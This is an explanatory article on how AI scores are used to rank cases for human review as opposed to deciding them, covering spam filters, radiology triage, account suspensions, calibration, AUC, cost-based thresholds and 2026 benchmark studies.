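# Ranking Scores and Verdicts: Using AI Scores to Order Human Review

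## Ranking cases for review and deciding them: the basic distinction

A ranking score is a number that software assigns to a case so that people can put many cases in order. A case may be a social media post, a conversation with a chatbot, a chest X-ray, a report of child neglect, or the log of an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own). Institutions use these scores for triage, which means deciding which cases people look at first, or at all, when there are far more cases than staff can read.

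A verdict is a finding about a case that leads to a consequence, such as a platform removing a post, a company banning a user or calling the police, or a school charging a student with cheating. A score can put cases in a sensible order and still be poor evidence about any one of them, yet institutions often use the same score both to rank cases and to decide them.

### From arrival to consequence

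An imaginary chat service handles a million conversations a day and has enough reviewers to read 500 of them. This is modest compared with ChatGPT, which had close to a billion weekly users in mid-2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). The service wants to find users who are planning to hurt somebody. A model scores each conversation as it arrives, and software sorts the day's conversations by score and keeps the top 500. A reviewer reads each of these and decides whether it shows such a plan. The service then either takes action against the user or does nothing. Reviewers read only one conversation in 2,000, so nobody reads the other 999,500, whatever they contain.

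The score can come from a very simple operation. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a working system that screens images and their accompanying text for low-quality content. Its model computes one raw value for the answer "yes, this is low quality" and another for "no", and the system turns the pair into a single number:

$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{no}}} + e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}$$

The result always lies between 0 and 1, but treating it as a probability would require checking whether items scoring 0.7 turn out to be bad about 70% of the time. Sorting doesn't require this check, because halving every score would leave the list in the same order. "Ranking score" here therefore means a number that people use only to order cases, without claiming that its size is a probability.

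In *PinSieve*, items that score below a review threshold pass automatically, and the rest go to a human reviewer. The operators set the threshold to keep the share of bad items that slip through under a target, and they audit a sample of what passed. The chat service can't choose its threshold, which is the score of the day's 500th-ranked conversation, so a conversation that a reviewer would read on a quiet day may go unread on a busy one.

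An action threshold is the score above which a consequence follows without a fresh human judgement. One system can use scores both to trigger such consequences and to rank cases for human review. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) explains that the company's software may remove content when it is nearly certain of a violation, and ranks less certain cases for review teams. Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* describes a similar division for the company's hosted AI models, in which automated review comes first and staff may step in when its confidence is too low in a complex case. Under that arrangement, people may never see the cases where the software is most confident.

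A post can rank high in a review queue without being strongly suspected of breaking the rules. Meta orders its queue by how severe the possible harm is, how fast the content is spreading, and how likely it is to break the rules, so a post can reach the top mainly because thousands of people are sharing it. This order is sensible because a mistake about that post would matter more, but a reviewer who assumes that a post at the top probably breaks the rules has misunderstood the ranking.

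### Which to read first, and what it is

People use scores to help decide which case to read first and whether a case is what they suspect. Reading order depends on comparing cases. If one conversation scores 0.93 and another 0.88, a reviewer with time for only one has a reason to open the one with the higher score. Both users may turn out to be novelists asking how poison works, but the order was still useful if conversations further down were even less likely to involve a real plan.

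Someone has to look at the case itself, and often at its context, to answer the other question. *CST* (2026), a paper on moderating web discussions, gives the example of the reply "I agree." The reply counts in favour of removal if it appears beneath a message calling for exclusion, but against removal beneath an objection. Many risk classifiers score each message on its own, so they would score both replies the same. They can still direct moderators to the right part of a discussion, but the moderators then need the original messages, with the links between replies intact, to check what happened.

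Chat companies describe a similar step. In OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, automated systems flag an account or conversation and trained staff then assess it in context. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* says only that its team "may" review flagged content. The same detection tools can also trigger immediate consequences, most of them small. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company typically warns the user or blocks the model's answer, may stop the user from sharing the chat, and bans the account in very limited circumstances.

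### Terms for how well a score works

Suppose that 200 of the day's million conversations involve a plan to hurt someone, and that 50 of those 200 are among the 500 flagged conversations that reviewers read. The base rate is the share of all conversations that involve such a plan, here 0.02%. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that involve one, here 50 out of 500, or 10%. Recall is the share of conversations involving such a plan that the system flags, here 50 out of 200, or 25%. In this example, nine in ten of the conversations that reviewers read involve no plan to hurt anyone, and three-quarters of the conversations that do involve one are never read.

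Two other measures describe the score itself. A score is calibrated if about 70% of the cases scored 0.7 are true cases, and likewise for other scores. AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen case that is not. Because AUC depends only on the order of the scores and calibration depends on their size, a score can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

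An override is a human decision that differs from the one indicated by the score or its default. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output over other evidence, or to miss what the machine did not flag. Threshold creep means gradually lowering a threshold, or attaching heavier consequences to it, without new evidence that the score is reliable enough to justify the change.

### A test for telling the uses apart

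A company can call its software a triage tool and still let it decide cases, so the name is a poor guide to what the software does. Three practical questions help show whether it ranks cases for review or decides them.

To tell whether a score ranks cases or decides them, we can ask whether anything would happen to the person if no human looked. If every reviewer at the chat service were ill for a day and the flagged users carried on as before, the score would only be ordering work. If some of those users lost their accounts that day, the software would have decided their cases, at least temporarily.

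Reviewers should be able to dismiss a case as easily as they can confirm it. A human reader does not help much if "confirm" takes one click and "dismiss" takes a written justification and a supervisor's approval. The reviewer will still dismiss the obvious mistakes, but in doubtful cases will be more likely to confirm because the form makes that less work, not because of anything in the conversation.

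If a case record says only "Score 0.94, confirmed", a later reader cannot tell whether the reviewer judged the case or merely approved the score. Someone else can check the finding if the reviewer records their reasons separately from the score, in a note that points to particular messages and explains why they amount to a plan and not a plot for a novel. If the reviewer cannot write such a note without mentioning the score, they probably based their decision on it.

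A "yes" to the question about what happens when nobody looks is enough to show that a score is producing verdicts. The questions about cost and reasons apply when a person does look, and they show whether that person is only signing off.

### A spam filter

A spam filter is a familiar scoring system, and by this test it issues verdicts. Microsoft's *Enable and Configure the Spam Confidence Level Threshold* defines an action threshold, the value at which the software identifies a message as potential spam and acts on it. One score can have several such thresholds. Microsoft's *Exchange spam confidence level (SCL) thresholds* describes one for quarantine, and any message below it goes on to a separate check for the junk folder.

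A spam filter's decision takes effect whether or not anyone reviews it. Gmail deletes messages in the spam folder after 30 days, according to Google's *Gmail messages are missing*. Until then, the recipient can review them and easily recover any that aren't spam. The recipient can't do this when the filter blocks a message outright, as it does with some suspected spam. Google's *Learn how Gmail blocks your messages* lists spam-like wording and a sender's history of sending spam as possible reasons, but nobody writes down the reasons for an individual decision.

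Few people object when a spam filter decides by score alone, and they are mostly right not to. Losing one newsletter does little harm, and having a person read every email would be impossible and unwelcome. Some verdicts are minor enough to leave to a score, though someone whose emailed job application was filtered out may disagree.

### A hospital scan moved up the reading list

Medicine has the clearest official definition of a tool that only orders cases. In 2018, after a request from the company Viz.ai, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created a category for software that alerts clinicians to urgent scans. FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) wrote the category into federal regulations. The software cannot mark a spot on the image or take any case out of the reading queue, and ordinary care remains the default for every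 patient. The agency warned that clinicians might use the alert as a diagnosis and that moving one patient up might delay another. In April 2026 the FDA refused to exempt such software from review before sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*.

A large trial shows that reordering cases alone may have little effect on outcomes. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, studied 93,326 chest X-rays at five English hospital trusts. On randomly chosen days, the software moved suspicious X-rays up for immediate reporting. Staff could see its markings on the images every day, so the trial tested only the change of order. Reordering cut the median wait for a report from 47 hours to 34.1. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with reordering and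 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers think the faster reports probably still came too late to change what happened next, in hospitals with little spare capacity for follow-up scans.

In the trial, nothing happened to a patient solely because of a high score, and staff could disagree with the software. Their reports differed from its findings on 30.3% of the X-rays. Experts re-examined 26,505 of these disagreements and found nothing to act on in 21,511. But staff could still be wrong when they disagreed. Of the 558 people who turned out to have lung cancer, 53 had an X-ray that the software marked abnormal and staff reported as normal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days when both the software and staff had marked the X-ray abnormal.

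Ranking and deciding are harder to separate when the tool that orders the scans also helps to write the report. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which eight radiologists in Singapore read 1,054 chest X-rays twice, four weeks apart. In the first session they worked without AI, in order of arrival. In the second, software sorted the X-rays into four levels of urgency, which the researchers used "solely" to order the list. But the same system also suggested findings, each with a heat map and a probability, which the radiologists could accept or reject for the report. For X-rays at the "normal" level, the median time from opening the image to finishing the report fell from two minutes to 12 seconds.

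Radiologists were evidently free to reject the software's suggestions, since they removed at least one in 46.7% of cases. They added a finding that the software had not flagged in only 3.1%. The software may have missed little, or 12 seconds may be too short to notice much. The study measured speed and not accuracy, so its results don't show which explanation is correct.

### An account suspended pending review

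Now suppose the chat service suspends every user whose conversation scores above 0.95 and puts the conversation in the queue for a reviewer. The user loses access to the account before anyone reviews the conversation, though the company might call this triage because a person will make the final decision.

How much that matters depends on the wait. CTV News' *Albertans among users frustrated over suspended Instagram accounts* describes Talon Doak, a Calgary DJ whose business account Meta disabled over alleged child sexual exploitation and nudity. Doak appealed at once, expected an answer in one to two days, and had heard nothing after about 130 days. A wait that long punishes the user, whatever a reviewer eventually finds. The user also has to do the work of getting the decision reversed. One Instagram user whom AARP advised had to turn from side to side in front of a phone camera as part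 of an appeal, and was refused within minutes.

Some systems may have no human reviewer. Meta said in March 2026 that it would give AI more power to judge accounts and handle appeals, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026). The company defends this by saying that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. If so, that is a serious argument for letting software decide more cases. But the software would still be deciding cases rather than ranking them for human review, and better average accuracy doesn't help a wrongly banned user who cannot get a hearing.

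There is also a case for acting before a full review. The Oversight Board's *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case* concerns an Instagram account that had posted images of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. The board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, agreed with the permanent ban but criticised the company for not reviewing the threats quickly enough, which had left the journalist exposed. The board also wanted platforms to give banned users detailed reasons, disclose automation's role, and prioritise human review in edge cases. It suggested a fixed-length suspension as a possible middle course where there are mitigating factors.

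A suspension pending review is best classed as two decisions. The first is the suspension itself, a provisional verdict determined by the score. The second is the reviewer's later finding, which may be careful but doesn't make the suspension any less automatic. The European Union has taken much the same view for people who work through digital labour platforms, such as drivers and couriers. Under its Platform Work Directive, a human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law.

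## What a ranking score does and does not say

A company that suspends users whose conversations score above 0.95 isn't necessarily acting on near-certainty. A conversation that scores 0.95 may have a 95% chance of involving a real plan to hurt someone, or a 12% chance, or less than 1%, and the review queue could be in the same order in all three cases. The chance depends on how the software produces its scores and on how rare such plans are.

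### Order and AUC

As a formula, AUC is the chance that a random true case outscores a random other case, with a tie counting as half:

$$\text{AUC} = P(S_{\text{true}} > S_{\text{other}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(S_{\text{true}} = S_{\text{other}})$$

Suppose the imaginary chat service scores five conversations. Two involve a plan to hurt someone and score 0.9 and 0.6. The other three are harmless and score 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. Pairing each of the first two with each harmless one gives six pairs. The conversation at 0.9 scores higher than all three harmless ones, and the one at 0.6 scores higher than two of them. The conversation with the plan therefore scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give about 0.5, and a perfect order would give 1.

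Cubing every score gives 0.729, 0.216, 0.343, 0.064 and 0.008. The order is the same, the true case still scores higher in five of the six pairs, and the AUC is still 0.83. But anyone who reads the scores as probabilities would now give the second dangerous conversation a 22% chance of being dangerous instead of 60%. You can't tell from the AUC, even a perfect one, whether either figure is right.

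Some tools present their output as an order for review. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* describes Google's Content Safety API as giving each image or video a review priority, which is higher when abuse is more likely. Other tools return a ranking and a decision together. The model in OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* returns a yes-or-no flag and a score for each category of harm. A developer could use this output to sort posts by score or to remove every flagged post.

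### When 0.7 means 70%

A calibrated score, where 70% of the conversations scored 0.7 do involve a plan, can still be useless for sorting. If 100 of the service's million conversations involved a plan, software that gave every conversation a score of 0.0001 would be perfectly calibrated, but its AUC would be 0.5 because every comparison would be a tie.

Poor calibration is often easier to repair than poor ordering. If reviewers find that only 3% of the conversations scored 0.7 involve a plan, the service can relabel 0.7 as 0.03 and do the same for other scores, usually without changing the queue. But the new labels hold only for the kind of traffic that the reviewers checked. Bayes' rule, which combines a piece of evidence with the base rate, shows why:

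$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid s)}{P(\text{other}\mid s)} = \frac{P(s\mid \text{true})}{P(s\mid \text{other})} \times \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{other})}$$

The left side gives the odds that a case with score *s* is a true one. The first fraction on the right compares how often true cases and other cases receive that score, and the second is the base rate written as odds.

Suppose a developer calibrates the software on a test set in which half the cases are true. A score of 0.7 then means odds of 7 to 3, so true cases must receive that score about 2.33 times as often as other cases. The developer then runs the software on traffic in which one case in 100 is true. The odds that a case scored 0.7 is true are now 2.33 × 1/99, a probability of about 2.3%. If one case in 10,000 is true, the probability is about 0.02%. The AUC stays the same because it doesn't depend on the base rate.

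This calculation assumes that the spread of scores within each group, true cases and other cases, hasn't changed. But it may change if people planning violence learn to phrase things differently, or if a new horror game leads many users to write about fictional murders. The ordering can then get worse along with the calibration. Adjusting for the base rate won't fix that, so someone has to check a fresh sample of conversations.

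### A million conversations

Suppose that 100 of the chat service's million daily conversations involve a plan to hurt someone, rather than the 200 assumed earlier. The service's classifier has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, meaning it wrongly flags one in every 100 harmless conversations.

The classifier flags 95 of the 100 true cases. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless conversations, or 9,999 of them, for a total of 10,094. Its precision is therefore 95 out of 10,094, or 0.94%, which means more than 99 in every 100 flagged conversations involve no plan.

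The classifier's AUC must still be at least 0.94, because a random true case scores above the threshold 95% of the time, a random harmless one scores below it 99% of the time, and 0.95 × 0.99 is 0.94. Precision is low because true cases are rare. For half of its flags to be right at the same recall, the classifier could wrongly flag only 95 harmless conversations a day, or about one in 10,500.

Suppose that the 500 highest-ranked conversations, the only ones that reviewers have time to read, include 60 of the true cases.

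| Group of conversations | Involve a plan | Involve no plan | Share that involve a plan |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The 500 highest-ranked | 60 | 440 | 12% |
| The other 9,594 flagged | 35 | 9,559 | 0.36% |
| The 989,906 not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 0.0005% |

If reviewers picked 500 conversations at random each day, they would find one true case about every 20 days. They find 60 a day in the ranked queue, which is 1,200 times as many. Any service that wants to prevent violence should want that ranking. But 88% of the conversations in the queue are innocent. If the service banned everybody in it without reading the conversations, it would ban more than seven harmless users for each one planning an attack.

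Plans are much rarer further down the queue, where reviewers would have to read about 274 of the other flagged conversations to find each additional plan. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed plan could do and how much reviewers' time is worth. The score doesn't measure either of these. People who read only the queue won't see the five unflagged plans, and estimating how many plans go unflagged requires a separate check.

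### What AUC leaves out

Two scores can have the same AUC but differ greatly in how useful they are to reviewers. One classifier might put 60 of the 100 true cases among the top 500 conversations and scatter the other 40 at random through the million. Its AUC is about 0.80. Another might put all 100 true cases at around rank 200,000. Its AUC is also about 0.80, because each true case outscores about 80% of the harmless ones, but reviewers who read the top 500 conversations would find none of them. AUC counts every pair equally, and hardly any pairs involve conversations that reviewers will reach.

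Civil rights advocates object more broadly that a good AUC can conceal a choice of policy. Gerchick, Buskey and colleagues, from the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University, discuss PATTERN, a tool that scores how likely prisoners are to be rearrested or returned to custody after release, then uses thresholds to sort them into risk categories. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Department of Justice used PATTERN to help decide who could move from prison to home confinement, and gave priority only to prisoners in the "minimum" category. The department reportedly changed the threshold for that category in secret, so that far fewer people qualified.

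The change couldn't have affected PATTERN's AUC, which doesn't depend on where thresholds are set, but it could have determined whether a particular prisoner had a chance of going home. Gerchick and colleagues argue that setting such a threshold is a judgement about the value of freedom and the harm of imprisonment, and that officials shouldn't present it as a technical matter.

They also object to claims that a tool is racially neutral because of its AUC, and simple arithmetic supports their objection. If every score in one racial group is halved, the AUC within that group stays the same, but fewer of its members score above 0.5, and in a queue shared with other groups they all move down or stay where they are. This is a strong argument against treating AUC as proof that a tool is fair. AUC can still help to compare two ways of ordering the same cases, although a service that reads 500 cases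 a day would learn more by counting the true cases in the top 500 under each ordering.

### OpenAI's image classifier

A tool that OpenAI released in November 2026 shows why it matters which figure a developer reports. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced the tool, a classifier for images of child sexual abuse. Platforms already compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, but that method can't find new ones. The classifier estimates whether an uncatalogued image might be abusive.

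Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that, on images uploaded by users, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Each flagged image would therefore be about twice as likely to be abusive (1 / 0.52 ≈ 1.92). But the comparison doesn't show the classifier's precision, which is the share of flagged images that are abusive. Precision could have risen from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%. The difference matters to someone whose holiday photograph is flagged, because it determines how likely the flag is to be wrong.

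Companies that tested the classifier early gave more concrete figures, but each used a different denominator. Reviewers at fal, which hosts image and video generators, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At invideo AI, which makes video-generation software, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit, a content-moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

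The fal figure is the precision for only the classifier's most confident flags. The invideo AI figure counts bans, which depend on the company's rules as well as on what the images show. The SafetyKit figure is recall, the share of true cases that were caught. These results don't show that the classifier worked better at one company than another. Even if fal and invideo AI had counted in the same way, the company with a larger share of abusive uploads would tend to get higher precision from identical software.

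OpenAI (2026) also published a model card, a document that describes how developers built and tested a model and where it falls short. The card has separate sections on intended uses and on understanding precision. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls it the first such card for a classifier of this kind. ROOST has an interest in the classifier's success, because the classifier plugs into Coop, ROOST's free software for reviewing content. ROOST reports that the card explains why precision on real traffic can be very different from precision on a test set. The card also notes that the classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI has not tested it on video.

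OpenAI's conditions of access suggest human review, since an organisation must have a way to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US body that receives such reports. But an organisation can have reviewers and still act on some flags before anyone looks at the images. Coop, for example, offers both review queues and automated enforcement rules. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) lists both prioritising cases and filtering uploads among the common uses of such models. An investigator who uses the score to choose which report to open first can correct the score's mistakes, whereas an upload filter may block a picture without anyone seeing it.

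The model card also gives results by race. The main detection signal flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5–90.3% for the other racial groups reported. Rodriguez and colleagues warn that, if the test images resemble real ones, abuse of Black children may be more likely to go undetected.

A recall gap at one threshold can have different causes. The classifier may give images of Black children lower scores overall, or it may be worse at telling abusive images of them from harmless ones. Adjusting the scores could help with the first problem, but the second would require a better model. In either case, reviewers who start at the top of a shared queue are likely to reach abusive images of Black children later, if at all. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the gap, although disclosure alone doesn't help the children whose images the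 classifier misses. Other developers don't publish comparable figures, so outsiders can't tell whether their classifiers do any better.

### Measuring triage and verdicts separately

If ordering cases and deciding them are different tasks, a system may do well at one and badly at the other. Two studies from 2026 tested this with language models. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) simulated 51 days at a company, with 2,904 records of logins, messages, file transfers and other activity. Ten models first chose which employees to escalate for investigation. They were then given a fuller record for each escalated employee and classified that person as innocent, suspicious or a likely threat. The main results concern two guilty employees, one disgruntled and one malicious.

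Eight of the ten models did equally well at triage. Each escalated both guilty employees and one innocent man, Chris, which is a recall of 100% and a precision of two-thirds. Flynt combines the two into a single number called F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

All eight therefore scored 0.80 at triage. In their verdicts, Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2 cleared Chris and scored 1.0. The other six still treated him as a suspect and stayed at 0.80.

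The login to Chris's account from an unfamiliar device was a good reason to escalate him for investigation, and the investigation should have shown that he was the victim. The malicious employee had tricked him over the phone and logged in to his account 17 minutes later. Chris carried on working that day from his own phone and the company network. Two models cleared him on the grounds that the login didn't fit his usual devices or what he was doing at the time, so someone else must have been using his account. The other six also connected the login to the phone call, but they counted it against him.

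The gap between the models is based on this one invented employee, so it shows that triage and verdict scores can differ but not how often they do. The gap also depends on Flynt counting a verdict of "suspicious" as an accusation. At least one model, DeepSeek v3.2, chose that milder label for Chris, and its answer would have been much easier to defend if "suspicious" had meant "ask a colleague to look again".

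A model can also have a high verdict score and a low triage score. Llama 3.3 70B escalated 39 innocent employees along with the two guilty ones, which gave it a triage score of 0.093. Its verdict score was still 0.80, the same as models that escalated only three people. A company that looked only at verdict scores might buy a system that opens investigations into most of its staff.

In *TRIAGE-CPG*, Sava, Küchler and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models 600 Windows programs, half of them malware. Each model inspected a small part of each program's code and called the program benign, suspicious or malicious, with "suspicious" meaning that it needed deeper analysis. The paper counts these answers in two ways. The strict count treats only "malicious" as a flag, while the triage count also includes "suspicious", because either answer keeps malware from passing as benign.

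| Model | Count | Malware flagged | Harmless programs not flagged |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Strict | 65.0% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Triage | 77.3% | 93.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Strict | 60.3% | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Triage | 96.7% | 33.3% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the two percentages in each row. For Gemini, it rises from 0.805 under the strict count to 0.855 under the triage count. For DeepSeek, it falls from about 0.70 to 0.65. A laboratory with plenty of analysts might still prefer DeepSeek, which labeled only 10 of the 300 malware programs benign. But its analysts would have many more programs to review, since DeepSeek labeled 246 of the 600 programs suspicious and Gemini only 44.

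Among the programs DeepSeek did not label malicious, about a third were malware. The share was 44.3% among those it labeled suspicious, so analysts would find malware more often by reviewing those than by picking at random from all the programs not labeled malicious. The full test set was 50% malware, but that is the wrong baseline because it includes the programs DeepSeek had already labeled malicious.

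Gemini's suspicious pile was 84.1% malware, but that figure also depends on the test's even split between malware and harmless programs, as Sava and colleagues acknowledge. The pile contained 37 of the 300 malware programs and seven of the 300 harmless ones. If only one program in 100 were malware and Gemini flagged the same share of each kind, about 5% of the pile would be malware. Real files may also be harder to classify. The researchers used only files that at least ten antivirus engines had flagged or that none had. This excluded the disputed files, which an analyst might most want help with.

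### Scores that language models put into words

The malware test also gives some evidence about calibration when a language model states its suspicion in words. All eight models had the same instructions and the same limits on how much code they could read, but the programs they called "suspicious" turned out to be malware at different rates. The rate was 87.5% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 60.2% for GLM 5.2 and 44.3% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. An analyst who had learned from experience how seriously to take the word would have to relearn it if the laboratory changed models.

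The same model can also give the same program a different label when it is run again. Sava and colleagues ran Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite three times on the same 200 programs, using the setting meant to make its answers most repeatable. The runs agreed on 91% of verdicts. Most of the disagreements involved a change to or from "suspicious", so the doubtful programs were the most likely to get a different answer.

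Numerical confidence has similar problems. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested two models, Jev and Laya, on five sets of moderation decisions. These models read ordinary language, including a platform's rules, but return a choice, a probability or a position on a scale of two to ten steps instead of written text. They tested separately whether the models were more confident in right decisions than in wrong ones, and whether the confidence figures were accurate. They measured accuracy of the figures with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. A decision made with 80% confidence scores 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong.

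Jev's confidence helped select cases for human review in several of the tests, but it was "not consistently calibrated". Laya's was less useful for telling right decisions from wrong ones. A platform could therefore reasonably use Jev's confidence to choose what its moderators read, but it would be wrong to assume that decisions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Confidence in a decision is also different from suspicion that a post breaks a rule. A model may be 95% confident that a post breaks no rule, and a queue sorted by confidence alone would put that post near the top.

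Another weakness of ordering cases by a score from 1 to 10 is that many of them tie. Suppose a language model gives a 9 or a 10 to 1% of the chat service's million conversations, which is 10,000 conversations for 500 places in the queue. If more than 500 of them score 10, the choice of which ones a reviewer reads would have to depend on something else, such as time of arrival or the order of rows in the database. To find out how often a 10 marks a real plan, the service would have to read a random sample of the conversations that received one and count the real plans. If 12 in 100 were real, a 10 would mean a 12% chance of a real plan, until the model or the traffic changed.

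## Where to cut the queue, and when a score may act alone

A review threshold depends on capacity. If the chat service doubled its review staff, the threshold would drop from the score of the 500th conversation to that of the 1,000th, even though the conversations were no different. Staffing can't justify a threshold for acting automatically. To suspend users automatically, the company needs to know how likely each case is to be real and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

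### The cost of each mistake

Let *p* be the probability that a case is a true one. Let $C_{FP}$ be the cost of acting against someone wrongly (a false positive), and $C_{FN}$ the cost of leaving a true case alone (a false negative). Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$. Doing nothing has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$. Acting is at least as good as doing nothing when

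$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} \le p\,C_{FN}, \quad\text{which rearranges to}\quad p \ge \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

If a wrongful suspension is nine times as bad as a missed case, the service should suspend a user only when *p* is at least 0.9. The threshold drops to 0.1 if a missed case is nine times as bad as a wrongful suspension.

A place in the top 500 doesn't show that a conversation passes either bar, because there would be a top 500 even on a day when no user was planning violence. In the earlier million-conversation example, 12% of the top 500 involved a plan, so suspending all 500 users would make sense only if missing a plan were more than about seven times as bad as wrongly suspending a user. But during a wave of real threats, the conversation ranked 501st might easily pass the bar and still go unread.

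The bar also applies to each case separately. Suppose that 92% of conversations scoring above 0.95 are true cases, but only 60% of those scoring between 0.95 and 0.96 are. If the bar is 90%, the group as a whole meets it, but the service should raise its threshold because it is suspending users near the bottom of the group on evidence well short of the bar.

The bar for suspending a user depends on how much harm the suspension would prevent, which may be far less than the harm of an attack. Suppose a missed attack is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful suspension. If suspension always prevented the attack, the bar would be about 0.1%, low enough to suspend everyone the classifier flagged in the earlier example, though fewer than one in 100 of them had a plan. But somebody who loses a chat account can still hurt people. If suspension prevents only one attack in 100, suspending a user with a real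 plan avoids, on average, 10 times the harm of a wrongful suspension instead of 1,000 times, and the bar rises to 1/11, or about 9%.

### How much difference attention makes

Whether stepping in would change anything also matters for deciding what to read first. Napoleon's surgeon Dominique-Jean Larrey treated the worst wounds first instead of taking soldiers in order of arrival. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, might call this ordering by risk. Modern emergency triage instead gives priority to the patients who would benefit most.

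Imai and colleagues use this history to distinguish risk scores, which predict what will happen if nobody intervenes, from triage scores, which also take into account what would happen if somebody did.

Their main example is bail. A judge can release a defendant or require cash bail, and the defendant may or may not be arrested again. This gives four types of defendant:

| Type | If released | If the judge requires cash bail |
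|---|---|---|
| Safe | No new arrest | No new arrest |
| Backlash | No new arrest | New arrest |
| Preventable | New arrest | No new arrest |
| Hopeless | New arrest | New arrest |

Even a perfect risk score would rate "preventable" and "hopeless" defendants the same, although bail changes the outcome only for the preventable ones. Bail also looks equally successful for "safe" and "preventable" defendants, since neither group is arrested again, but the safe defendants didn't need it. Imai and colleagues let decision-makers count that needless harshness as a loss, which they call regret.

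Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so Imai and colleagues estimate averages from 9,855 cases in a trial in four Utah counties. Judges decided from paper files, and a random half of the defendants' files included a risk score based on age and criminal history. The researchers had the same files as the judges, which makes it more plausible that they could compare similar cases. Whether the score improved decisions depended on the harms the researchers assumed. Judges who saw the score required cash bail less often, so it looked better the more harmful the researchers assumed bail to be. The paper sets out a way to evaluate decisions and doesn't build a working triage score.

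A review queue can also be ordered by how much a review would reduce the risk. Suppose one user has a 90% chance of hurting someone if nobody reads the conversation and an 88% chance if a reviewer does, because the user gives no name or place. Another has a 30% chance that would fall to 10%, because the conversation names a school and a date. Reading the second conversation reduces the chance of harm by ten times as much, even though the second user's initial risk is only a third as high. Earlier attention can also make little difference, as in the chest X-ray trial in England, where moving suspicious scans up the list barely altered the time to diagnosis.

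A service will rarely know these numbers, but it can use rough substitutes. Severity, spread and timing matter because they determine how much harm a reviewer could prevent. At Pinterest, people engage with new items mostly in the first hours or days, so a decision made the next day comes too late for much of the audience. Irreversible harm also deserves an earlier look, because people who have read someone's home address may still remember it after the post is deleted.

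Review can also burden the person under review. A reviewer who opens a private conversation intrudes on the user, even if the reviewer then dismisses the case. In breast screening, a second radiologist can read a scan without troubling the woman, but calling her back for more tests can burden her. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, lists anxiety and unnecessary invasive procedures among the harms of false alarms. So even an institution with reviewers to spare may have good reason to review fewer cases.

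### Two thresholds with people in between

Human review gives the service a third option besides acting and doing nothing. Let *R* be the cost of a review, including the burden on the user, and suppose for simplicity that reviewers always reach the right answer. Review is the cheapest option when *R* is below both $p\,C_{FN}$ and $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$, or

$$\frac{R}{C_{FN}} < p < 1-\frac{R}{C_{FP}}$$

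With costs of 9 and 1 and a review cost of 0.1, the service should leave cases below 0.1 alone, act automatically above about 0.99, and send everything between to a person. Review at this low cost therefore raises the threshold for automatic action from 0.9 to about 0.99. As the review cost rises, the band sent to a person narrows, and at a cost of 0.9 it disappears, leaving a single threshold of 0.9. The band also narrows when reviewers make mistakes.

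Atri (2026), in *Deterministic Fuzzy Triage for Legal Compliance Classification and Evidence Retrieval*, tested a three-way split on contract clauses. Software marked a clause as compliant with a rule if its score was high enough and non-compliant if its score was low enough, and left the rest for a person to review. Atri chose the two thresholds on one set of clauses to automate as many decisions as possible with an error rate of 2% or less among them. One version of the model made no automatic errors on that set, but 3.18% of its automatic decisions on new clauses were wrong.

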